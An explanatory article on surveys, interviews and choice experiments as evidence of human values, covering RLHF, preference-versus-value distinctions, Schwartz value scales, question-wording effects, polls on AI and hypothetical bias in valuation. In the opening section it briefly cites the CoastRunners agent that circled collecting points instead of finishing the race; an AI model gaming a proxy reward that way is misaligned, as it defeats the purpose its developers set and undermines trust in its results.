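# Surveys, interviews and behavioural experiments as evidence about human values

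## What counts as evidence of a person's values

A value is something a person considers important or worth guiding choices by, such as honesty, health or loyalty to friends. Nobody can observe values directly, so pollsters, psychologists, economists and anthropologists infer them from what people say, what they choose and how they explain themselves. They have built many elicitation instruments, which are the questions, tasks and interview procedures that produce this evidence. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on the same kinds of evidence, because they train their systems on human judgements and want those systems to act on human values.

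### Why AI developers learn values from evidence

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses two cases to illustrate the difficulty of writing values into an AI system by hand. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an artificial agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The score was a proxy for racing well, and a system that optimises a proxy hard enough will find ways to increase it without serving its purpose. Since few people could list everything they care about, let alone weight each item, many researchers turned to value learning, in which the system infers what people value from examples of their conduct or judgement. Gabriel points out that this does not remove the moral question, because someone still has to decide whose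 conduct the system should learn from, and people can be mistaken in what they choose.

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe its three stages. Human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each response a score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had to consider whether a response was helpful, honest and harmless, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that their feedback was combined into a single reward signal. Such a signal does not distinguish a deep moral commitment from a passing taste.

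### Preferences and values

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, and it may or may not express a value. For example, a smoker who wants to quit may buy a packet every evening, which shows a preference for cigarettes over the money, yet tell a friend who asks that health matters more. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, analysed a 2022 national survey of United States households and found that 67.7% of adults who smoked wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. An assistant that learned from purchases alone would keep supplying cigarettes to people who want to quit. The survey answers may also be inaccurate, since nobody checked them with a biochemical test and some smokers may have given the answer that sounds respectable.

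People's behaviour can differ from their values for reasons other than weakness of will. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical digital assistant that answers a teacher's mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, and the assistant politely refuses because the teacher has refused such requests before, for the sake of consistency. But the teacher would have granted this one, because in a case this severe care for the student outweighs the rule. The earlier refusals were sincere, but they showed only what the teacher had decided on those occasions and not the considerations the teacher had weighed.

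Mathematically, a preference is just an ordering of two options. That ordering can be interpreted as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement that one option is better overall, but none of these interpretations includes the person's reason. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that without the reason, an AI system is unlikely to predict how a person's preferences extend to new options in a way the person would endorse. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) describes how people form goals by applying general values to a particular situation, then rank options according to those goals. The value behind a goal cannot always be inferred from the goal itself.

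Asking people outright for their values may not be enough. McKinlay and colleagues report from the literature they reviewed that people are bad at stating their values and struggle to express them without concrete examples.

### What a study may be after

Researchers studying a smoker's values might want to know what the smoker would choose, what the smoker says matters, or what the smoker would endorse on reflection. A tobacconist ordering stock needs to know only the choice. A pollster describing a country's moral outlook wants to know what people say matters, whether or not they live up to it. The designer of an assistant that will act for the smoker over many years has the most reason to care about what the smoker would endorse on reflection. This is also the hardest to establish, because no one can observe it directly. Researchers have to infer it from answers and choices, using some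 theory of which ones to trust.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, make a related distinction in economics between the preferences that would make sense of a person's observed actions and what they call normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. One of their examples shows that choices alone may not even settle what a person would choose. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period later, and the person gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. Well in advance, the task is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, so the person plans to do it. On the day itself it is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so the person puts it off. Attempts to stop smoking can follow this pattern. The plan and the delay are both choices, but they reveal opposite preferences, and a researcher can't say which one counts without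 an assumption that goes beyond the choices themselves.

Gabriel lists six things an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, a person's interests, and values, by which he means what the system morally ought to do. An elicitation study alone can't establish the last two. It can show what people believe is good for them or right, but those beliefs may be wrong.

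### Stated and revealed preference, reliability and validity

A stated preference is one that a researcher infers from what a person says, including answers to hypothetical choices. A revealed preference is one that a researcher infers from a choice with real consequences for the chooser. For example, a person who says "I would pay ten pounds to protect that wood" is stating a preference, which they would reveal by handing over the money. By this definition, an RLHF annotator who marks one response as better gives a stated preference, because the annotator does not bear the consequences of the response.

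Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and validity is the degree to which it measures what its makers intend. An instrument can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri and colleagues give the case of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The annotator may give the same verdicts week after week and so pass a consistency check, but if the developers had emotional support in mind, they have measured something else.

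Testing a questionnaire for reliability and validity is laborious. Hegemann and colleagues wanted to measure whether users feel that an AI system shares their values. They started with 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier studies, cut and reworded them, had experts judge whether the remaining items fitted the concept, and then had 607 users rate scenarios in which the system was more or less aligned. This produced a 13-item scale. In a separate sample of 259 people, answers to the items were consistent with one another, which is evidence of reliability. To test validity, they compared the scale's scores with established measures of related attitudes, such as trust in a system and finding it creepy, and the scale would have failed if it had merely repeated the trust questionnaire.

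### A model of choice between two options

Anyone who wants to turn choices into numbers needs a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the random utility model. Each option has a utility for the person, written u, which stands for how much the person values it. At the moment of choice a random error is added to each utility, and the person takes whichever option then has the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing A over B is

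P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

When the utilities are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance of choosing A. When A's utility is higher by 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the chance is 1/1.33, or about 75%. A difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. Researchers usually run the calculation backwards. If they observe that people choose A three times in four, they conclude that its utility is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, which is about 1.1. Reward models in RLHF commonly use the same formula, and developers look for the numbers that make the annotators' verdicts most probable.

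Only the difference between the utilities matters, so utilities of 5 and 3.9 predict the same choices as 1.1 and 0. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a more general version in which a factor β multiplies the utilities. At β = 0 choice is pure chance, and as β grows the person picks the better option more reliably. The unit of utility is arbitrary too, because choices depend only on β times the difference. A difference of 1.1 with β at 1 gives a 75% chance of picking the better option, and so does a difference of 2.2 with β at one half, so a careful person with a mild preference makes the same choices as a distracted person with a strong one. In principle, choices don't even establish which option the person prefers. If the utilities are reversed and β is made negative, the formula describes someone who strives for what they like least and behaves exactly as before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite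 a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out this absurd reading. Ruling it out requires an assumption from outside the data, usually that people are more or less trying to get what they want.

The model also requires that a stable utility exists, that errors are random, and that the options mean the same thing to everyone. Any of these conditions can fail. Ghafouri and colleagues set out much the same conditions for RLHF and accept that many tasks meet them, particularly where one response is plainly better.

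If someone's choices are only partly stable, say A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues are willing to call that a weak preference and let developers train on it. But a person with no opinion also produces percentages, and the formula converts those into utilities too. It also can't represent some hard choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal, but the formula would treat an even split between the two as indifference.

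Errors may be systematic. Suppose annotators give a bonus of 1.1 in log-odds to whichever response they read first. They will then choose the first of two equally good responses about 75% of the time, and if response A always comes first, the bonus will look like a preference for A. Shuffling the order corrects this particular bias, but only if the researcher thinks to do it.

Annotators may interpret "helpful" differently. If one looks for information and another for comfort, the average of their verdicts may describe neither. Pooling hides disagreement even when annotators agree on the meaning. If A receives 75% of the choices, the formula returns 1.1 whether everyone leans mildly towards A or three quarters of the group always choose A and the rest never do.

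Ghafouri and colleagues offer a first measurement of how much inconsistent annotators affect results. They removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data and rechecked which prompts the majority considered harmful. The majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for a decision about data cleaning. It does not prove that the remaining ratings were closer to anyone's values, since consistent ratings can still measure the wrong thing.

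### How alignment researchers use the words

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether researchers who try to align AI systems with human values explain what values are. They started with four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with values. Two team members annotated each of the 94. Of these papers, 79% contained neither a definition nor a description of values. In 82%, researchers used preferences as a stand-in for values, and in 90% they treated values as measurable.

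The first of these figures is less reliable than it looks. The annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but their Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.22. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, but a version that corrects for this was still only 0.50. They agreed more often, 85.5% of the time, on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles. The choice of starting papers matters more, because three of the four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. A collection of papers that cite them was likely to lean towards preferences, so 82% is a poor estimate for alignment research as a whole. Hegemann and colleagues express a similar reservation and point to ETHICS, a set of tests for language models whose makers did specify moral criteria.

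The confusion itself is probably real, because McKinlay and colleagues also found it using a different method. They searched a general database by keyword, reviewed 172 papers, and found authors using values, goals and preferences interchangeably, though only one person did the coding and they don't report how many papers did this. Some developers have been careful to distinguish these terms. The InstructGPT team, quoted by Smart and colleagues, wrote that their procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to human values in any broader sense.

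### How the kinds of evidence differ

The main kinds of evidence differ in what respondents stand to gain or lose, how freely they can answer, and who chooses the options.

| Evidence | At stake for the respondent | Freedom of the answer | Who sets the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | Usually nothing | A listed answer or a point on a scale | The researcher |
| Hypothetical choice | Nothing material | One of the options on offer | The researcher |
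| Interview | Mostly the interviewer's good opinion | The respondent's own words | The respondent, within the interviewer's topics |
| Paid experiment | A real payment | One of a few permitted acts | The researcher |
| Everyday behaviour | The full consequences | Whatever money, law and habit allow | Employers, sellers, other people, chance |

RLHF comparisons belong with the hypothetical choices, with the peculiarity that a language model usually writes the options.

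Even when the stakes are high, everyday behaviour is not the best evidence for every purpose, because it covers only the choices that people actually face. Gabriel observes that this leaves out rare situations such as emergencies, where people's values may matter most. The way options are presented can also influence everyday choices, even when no researcher wrote them. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were in the plan at the same point. Real money was at stake under both rules, and an observer who knew only the enrolment figures might have concluded that one group cared far more about old age than the other.

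## Survey questions and rating scales

A survey researcher can ask employees how much they care about old age, which enrolment figures for a pension plan can't show. In a rating question, people score each item separately, for instance by placing honesty on a scale from "not important at all" to "extremely important". In a ranking question, they put the items in order of importance, and in an open question they answer in their own words. The same person's answers can differ between these formats. A parent might rate honesty and obedience in a child as equally important, put honesty first when a ranking rules out ties, and mention neither in an open answer because kindness comes to mind first.

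### Schwartz's value questionnaires

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed a theory of ten basic values and several questionnaires to measure them. In the theory, each value stands for a goal, and the values fall into four groups. Researchers presume that values underlie many of the attitudes and actions they want to explain. The European Social Survey (2023), a long-running survey of public attitudes, has published Schwartz's proposal to include values in the survey.

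| Group | Values | What people who hold them seek |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Independence, novelty, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Success by social standards, control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety, restraint, respect for custom |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of people close to them, of all people and of nature |

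Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a person can often pursue both with one action. For example, someone who seeks promotion may be pursuing both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict, as power does with universalism. Because the values form a continuum, researchers can divide the circle more finely, and a later version of the theory has 19 values.

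*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four of the questionnaires. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 abstract items, such as "equality" and "wealth". Respondents pick their most and least important values, then rate the rest against these. This works only if people have already put their values into words. The Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes someone and asks respondents how similar that person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One item for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time", and one for conformity is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Schwartz reasons that people can recognise their own values in a description even if they have never named them.

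The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version of the portraits, which most people finish in two to five minutes. Its measurements are rough because it has only about two items for each value. Alpha, a measure of how closely answers to items about the same value go together, averages 0.57 across the ten values, out of a maximum of 1. For a newer 57-item version it averages 0.77. Even so, the short version separated all ten values in 79% of the 71 samples that Schwartz examined. Those samples were large and came from relatively developed countries, and Schwartz notes that both conditions tend to make the separation clearer.

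### Centring scores on each person's own mean

Some people give high ratings to everything. To compare people's priorities, researchers often centre the scores, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings.

| Value | Ana's rating | Ana, centred | Ben's rating | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
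| Security | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Power | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

On the raw ratings, Ana seems to care as much about power as Ben does about benevolence, since both gave a 4. After centring, their priorities are identical. Schwartz considers relative priority the more useful measure because behaviour usually depends on a trade-off between values that favour an action and values that oppose it.

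However, Ana may really care more than Ben about all four things, and centring removes that difference. Centring also makes each score depend on the others. If Ana came to value power more and raised her rating from 4 to 6, her mean would rise to 5.5 and her other three centred scores would each fall by half a point, although her feelings about those values had not changed.

The same constraint affects correlations. Ten centred scores always add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. If each score has variance σ² and the average correlation between them is r, then 10σ² + 90rσ² = 0, which gives r = −1/9, or about −0.11. An analyst should therefore expect a slight negative correlation between values from the arithmetic alone.

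Centring also doesn't correct for how widely people spread their answers. Suppose Carla rates the same four values 6, 3, 3 and 0. Her centred scores are +3, 0, 0 and −3, in the same order as Ana's and Ben's but three times as far apart. Carla may feel more strongly than they do, or she may just tend to choose the ends of the scale.

### From question to answer

Survey psychologists divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and reporting it. Bias can enter at each step.

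Respondents may understand two logically equivalent questions differently. In 1941 Rugg asked Americans about speeches against democracy. When asked whether to allow them, 75% said no, but when asked whether to forbid them, only 54% said yes. Forbidding probably sounds harsher than not allowing. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, report that Klein and colleagues observed the same effect in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages.

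A single word can change how people answer a survey question. In a 1974 telephone survey, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion "should be allowed to speak", and 65.8% said yes. In another randomly chosen group, which heard "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries and found the effect in only five, the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands. It appeared where freedom was an especially prominent value, which they judged from European Social Survey answers and the words of national anthems. Anthems are a crude guide to what citizens care about, and eleven countries are few for such a comparison. Still, if the explanation is right, the wording effect is partly evidence of a value, because the added word changes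 the answers only of people who care about freedom.

Survey respondents sometimes forget facts such as visits to the doctor, but the greater difficulty with questions about values is that people answer from whatever is on their minds, including the previous question. When Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans in 1948 whether the country should admit communist reporters, 37% said yes, compared with 73% of those who had first answered whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. The earlier question reminded people of the reverse case and of the norm that both sides should be treated alike. In Klein and colleagues' replications, the effect was statistically significant in only 13 of 36 samples. It was clear when the samples were pooled, and it varied between samples no more than chance could explain, so many of the samples were probably too small to detect it.

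Forming a judgement takes effort, so people may satisfice, or settle for an acceptable answer without looking for the best one. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) looked for this in the 1980 General Social Survey, for which interviewers visited a representative sample of American adults. They analysed the answers of 468 people who had rated how important it was for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty, good manners and self-control. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. People with less education varied their ratings less. Krosnick and Alwin had predicted that parents would vary their ratings more than people without children, but they did not. The study had no direct measure of effort, so some respondents may sincerely have thought all 13 qualities very important.

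Respondents who rate every item about the same can change what a study finds. Studies that asked people to rank desirable qualities in children found that those who valued self-direction cared much less about conformity. When people rated the qualities instead, the correlation between the two was only −0.12. As Krosnick and Alwin removed more of the respondents with uniform ratings, the correlation strengthened to −0.47, closer to the ranking results. They inferred that satisficing, or answering with little effort, had hidden the conflict between the two values.

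However, removing these people could by itself produce a negative correlation. Suppose people rate two unrelated qualities either 1 or 5, with all four combinations equally common. If a researcher drops everyone who gave two equal ratings, only 1-and-5 and 5-and-1 remain, and the correlation becomes −1. Krosnick and Alwin checked that the spread of the underlying values had not changed between subsamples, but that does not rule out this effect. Their results are good evidence that ratings and rankings can lead to different conclusions, but weaker evidence that the rankings are correct.

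Letting respondents say they have no opinion can matter even more. Schuman and Presser asked whether Russian leaders wanted to get along with America and whether Arab nations wanted peace with Israel. People who said yes to one question were much more likely to say yes to the other. When the researchers first asked respondents whether they had an opinion and excluded those who did not, the correlation fell to zero. Answers from people without opinions, known as non-attitudes, may have created the original pattern.

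At the last step, reporting, people have habits in how they use a scale, called response styles. Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with any statement, and extreme responding is the habit, like Carla's, of choosing the end points. Every item in Schwartz's portraits describes something as important, so a tendency to say "like me" raises all the scores together, and centring removes most of the effect. Researchers can't correct a questionnaire about a single attitude this way. Response styles also vary between countries, and researchers can't easily predict them from a respondent's background. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* reports that younger and less educated people gave more "don't know" answers in several surveys, but no age or education group showed a particular habit across all or almost all of them.

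Social desirability bias also affects ratings, when respondents change an answer to make a better impression, as some smokers may do when they say they want to quit. Centring does not correct this bias, because the pressure to look good affects some values more than others. Respondents may overstate benevolence and understate power, which distorts the differences between values that centring preserves.

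### What open questions add

In all these studies, researchers chose the items that people could rate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* instead analysed open answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, collected for the PRISM dataset. Participants imagined giving an AI system a set of core principles and wrote two to five sentences about how it should and should not behave. A researcher then sorted the answers into categories based largely on Schwartz's theory.

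Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and no other value came up in more than 23%. A closed survey could have produced a similar figure but would probably have missed how differently people understood the word. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Some wanted reliable sources and the consensus of experts, while others wanted the system to set out every side and let them decide. A few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. All of these people would tick "truthful" on a list, but a system that deferred to expert consensus would satisfy some and annoy others.

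Participants also disagreed about whether AI should seem human. About 15% mentioned the subject, and of these, 57% wanted AI to seem human, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Participants often attached conditions, for example that a system should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Neither a rating scale nor a choice between two responses can record such a condition.

Open answers also have weaknesses. The typical answer was about 40 words long and covered whatever came to mind first. No one asked for a forgiving AI system, but some people might still want one. People may also leave out qualities that they take for granted. Open questions avoid the effects of list order, but any examples they include can still influence the answers. This question suggested that AI might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and many participants said so.

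Researchers must also interpret open answers. When a second person independently coded a tenth of them, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Much of the disagreement arose because the two coders consistently understood categories such as helpfulness and customisation differently. In a closed survey, respondents may interpret the same category differently without anyone noticing. Open answers let researchers see some of these differences, but the coders' interpretations then affect the percentages.

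### Five surveys about AI

Surveys of public opinion about AI can be used to check how much wording matters outside an experiment. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys for the website Our World in Data. He included only surveys with probability samples, meaning that pollsters picked people at random. Careful wording can't correct for the kind of sample that an opt-in poll, which anyone can join, can produce. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3% did.

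The five pollsters asked different questions about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup asked whether AI does more harm than good, with "equal amounts" as a possible answer (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years, also with an "equal" option (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll asked by telephone whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, according to WKJC's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

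| Survey | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% | None reported | 34% |
| Ipsos, from WKJC | 57% | None reported | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the format. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good. In the poll without a middle answer, the negative share was 16 points higher and the positive share 25 points higher. The comparison is loose, because Gallup asked on the web about society and Quinnipiac asked by telephone about daily life, but it suggests that more of the people who choose "equal" lean positive than negative. If so, Pew's ratio of more than five negative answers to one positive overstates how lopsided opinion is.

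Pew's question also resembles a ranking, since respondents have to compare two feelings. Quinnipiac had people rate each feeling separately. It found that 35% were at least somewhat excited about AI and 80% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. An excited person who is slightly more concerned counts as excited in Quinnipiac's figures but not among Pew's 9%.

Roser concludes that the overall picture is negative however pollsters ask. That seems right for broad questions about AI, but it does not hold for every question. In the same Ipsos poll in which 57% called AI bad for society, 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad for them. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and only 16% a negative one. A developer who wanted to know whether people would welcome AI in medicine would learn little from asking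 about AI in general.

Even a question that exaggerates the gap can still show change over time. The share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. Pew used the same wording both times, so the wording can't explain the rise.

### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers can balance a questionnaire by including statements that point in opposite directions. Suppose someone who agrees with everything gives 4 out of 5 both to "children should obey their parents" and to "children should question their parents". The researcher reverses the second score to 2, so the average is 3, the midpoint. This keeps the tendency to agree (acquiescence) from looking like support for obedience. But it makes the questionnaire longer, and the person now looks like a moderate, which may be no more accurate. Changing the order of the answers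 has a similar limit. Pew swaps its first two answers for some respondents, which evens out any advantage of coming first across the whole sample but does not correct any single person's answer.

Rankings prevent people from calling everything extremely important, but they take more work and don't show whether someone cares deeply about all the items or about none. As with centring, one item can rise only if another falls. The Schwartz Value Survey, which combines choosing and rating, takes 10 to 20 minutes, and Schwartz considers it problematic online because respondents must read through lists of items before they start. Respondents can satisfice in rankings too, although Krosnick and Alwin thought this affected conclusions less seriously than in ratings.

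Anonymity reduces the incentive to make a good impression, so a researcher may let people answer on a screen without an interviewer, or collect no names. But if no interviewer is present, nobody can clear up a misunderstanding or notice that a respondent has stopped paying attention. A researcher who collects no names also needs some identifying code to match the same person's answers over time.

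A list experiment conceals most respondents' views on a sensitive statement, even when an interviewer is present. The researcher gives half the sample, chosen at random, a list of four harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I would be unhappy if my child married someone of another religion". If the first group agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the researcher estimates that 30% agree with the sensitive one. People in the second group reveal their own view only if they agree with all five statements or none.

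A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of statements they agree with, its margin of error is about 9 percentage points. A direct question to all 2,000 would have a margin of about 2 points, and a list experiment would need roughly 16 times as many people to match that. It also gives only a figure for the group, so an AI system can't use it to learn what a particular user values.

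### Do self-reports predict behaviour?

A more basic objection is that answers predict conduct too poorly to be worth correcting. *Attitudes versus Actions* (Wicker, 1969) reviewed studies comparing what people said about something with what they did, and found correlations that were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. In a smaller example, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* checked 50 PRISM conversations and found two in which the user had chosen the response with the most factual errors, although truthfulness was the most common request in the survey. This is weak evidence against the survey answers, because a person who values truth can still fail to spot an error.

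Defenders of self-reports can reply that poor measurement makes the relation between self-reports and behaviour look weaker than it is. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the value scores and the record of behaviour both had a reliability of 0.57, the average alpha of the short Schwartz questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.53 would appear as about 0.30 (0.53 × 0.57). Wicker's figure is therefore compatible with a much stronger connection, though the formula can't establish that there is one.

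Bardi and Schwartz (2003) provide more direct support in *Values and Behavior*, which compared people's value scores with their everyday behaviour. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviour that expressed them, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were weakly related. They suggested that social pressure explains the difference, since people may help a colleague because others expect it, whatever their values. Their evidence on behaviour also consisted of reports, which came from participants, partners and peers.

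Schwartz adds that values relate to other characteristics in an orderly way. Religiosity, for example, correlates most strongly with tradition, and the correlation usually weakens step by step in both directions around the circle of values to hedonism, where it is weakest or negative. Random answers would not produce this pattern, but a shared bias might contribute to it, since religious people may feel they ought to endorse tradition.

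A modest correlation is more useful for comparing groups than for predicting what one person will do. Suppose half of a population volunteers, and volunteering has a correlation of 0.30 with scoring in the top half on some value. Then 65% of the high scorers volunteer and 35% of the low scorers do. That is a large difference for a pollster comparing the two groups, but an assistant that used the score to guess whether each person volunteers would be wrong 35% of the time.

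## Hypothetical answers checked against real payments and real acts

General values such as benevolence predict particular acts only loosely. Economists test more directly whether people do what they say, by asking one group what they would pay for something and offering another group the same thing for real money. If the first group names higher sums, the difference is called hypothetical bias. The term also covers the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do.

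### Pricing what nobody sells

Governments often want to know the value of things that have no market. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, gives the example of returning wolves to Yellowstone National Park. Some people would pay just to know that wolves live there, but nothing they buy or do reveals this. Contingent valuation estimates such values with surveys. Researchers describe the change and how people would pay for it, such as through a tax, then ask either the most they would pay or whether they would pay a specific price.

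In the yes-or-no version, researchers vary the price between respondents. Suppose 70% say yes to £10 a year, 50% to £25 and 20% to £60. The median is £25. A cautious estimate of the mean counts only the first £10 from 70% of people, the next £15 from 50% and the next £35 from 20%, which gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.2 × 35 = £21.50 per person. With ten million taxpayers, that is £215 million a year to compare with the project's cost. About a third of this sum depends on the yes answers at £60, from respondents who don't have to pay what they accept in the survey.

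### A mechanism that rewards the true answer

An instrument is incentive compatible if respondents can't do better than answer truthfully. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a well-known example in 1964. Suppose Dina would pay at most £6 for a mug. She writes down a price, and the experimenter then draws one of ten equally likely prices, from £0.50 to £9.50 in steps of £1. If the drawn price is lower than hers, she buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

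| Price Dina writes | Drawn prices at which she buys | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| £4 | £0.50 to £3.50 | £1.60 |
| £6 | £0.50 to £5.50 | £1.80 |
| £8 | £0.50 to £7.50 | £1.60 |

Her gain from a purchase is £6 minus the drawn price. If she writes £6, her possible gains are £5.50, £4.50, £3.50, £2.50, £1.50 and £0.50, which add up to £18, or an average of £1.80 per draw. If she writes £4, she misses two bargains, at £4.50 and £5.50. If she writes £8, she may have to buy at £6.50 or £7.50, which is more than the mug is worth to her. Writing her true value gives her the highest average gain because her answer determines whether she buys, but not the price she pays. In a hypothetical survey, no answer earns her anything, so she has no financial reason to give the true one.

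An experimenter can't sell a wolf population to one person, because everyone benefits from the wolves, including people who paid nothing. For such public goods, Loomis sets out three conditions, proposed by Carson and Groves, that give respondents a reason to answer sincerely. Respondents must believe that the survey may influence a decision, the question must be a yes-or-no vote, and payment must be compulsory for everyone if the proposal passes. If the tax is £20, someone who values the wolves at £30 gains £10 if the proposal passes and does best to vote yes, while someone who values them at £10 loses £10 and does best to vote no.

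Donations do not meet the last condition. People may say they would donate in the hope that someone sets up a fund, then leave others to pay for it. Hypothetical donations can therefore overstate what people think the wolves are worth, and real donations can understate it. Many studies of hypothetical bias compare hypothetical donations with real ones, so some of the bias they find may come from real donations being too low.

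### How far people overstate

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) combined 28 studies that had used the same procedure for hypothetical and real payments. Across their 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35. At that ratio, people who say they would pay £13.50 actually pay £10. The mean ratio was 2.60 because the ten highest ratios averaged 10.3, while the other 73 averaged 1.54.

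In *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019) later collected 462 comparisons from 87 studies and concluded that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. This figure is a mean, so it isn't directly comparable with 1.35.

| Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, all 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
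| Atozou and colleagues, 291 without a remedy for the bias | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| Atozou and colleagues, 171 with a remedy | 1.42 | 1.08 |

The two reviews nearly agree on the typical comparison. Loomis reports ratios of about 3 from two earlier reviews and says the difference arises mostly because they included studies that asked what people would accept to give something up. Murphy and colleagues doubt that such questions are worse in general. In one of the earlier reviews, only eight observations came from such questions, and the two most extreme came from a single study that used different procedures for the hypothetical and real values.

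In *Understanding hypothetical bias*, the largest of these reviews, Penn and Hu (2018) examined 131 studies to find what makes the bias larger or smaller. Contrary to common belief, auctions did little better than a referendum question. Choice experiments, in which people pick between options that differ in price and other features, reduced the bias. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people chose than when they named a sum. The two tasks may draw on different kinds of thinking, since people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. The reviews conflict on other factors. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, though nearly all of the students had answered in group settings, while Penn and Hu found no clear effect.

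Murphy and colleagues were most confident that the bias grows with the stated amount. Their model predicts that people who say they would pay $10 will actually pay about $10, but that those who say $32.50 will pay only half of it. This pattern may be partly an artefact, because if chance raises a group's stated value, it also raises the ratio of stated to actual payment. High stated values will therefore tend to come with high ratios even if the true bias is the same in every group.

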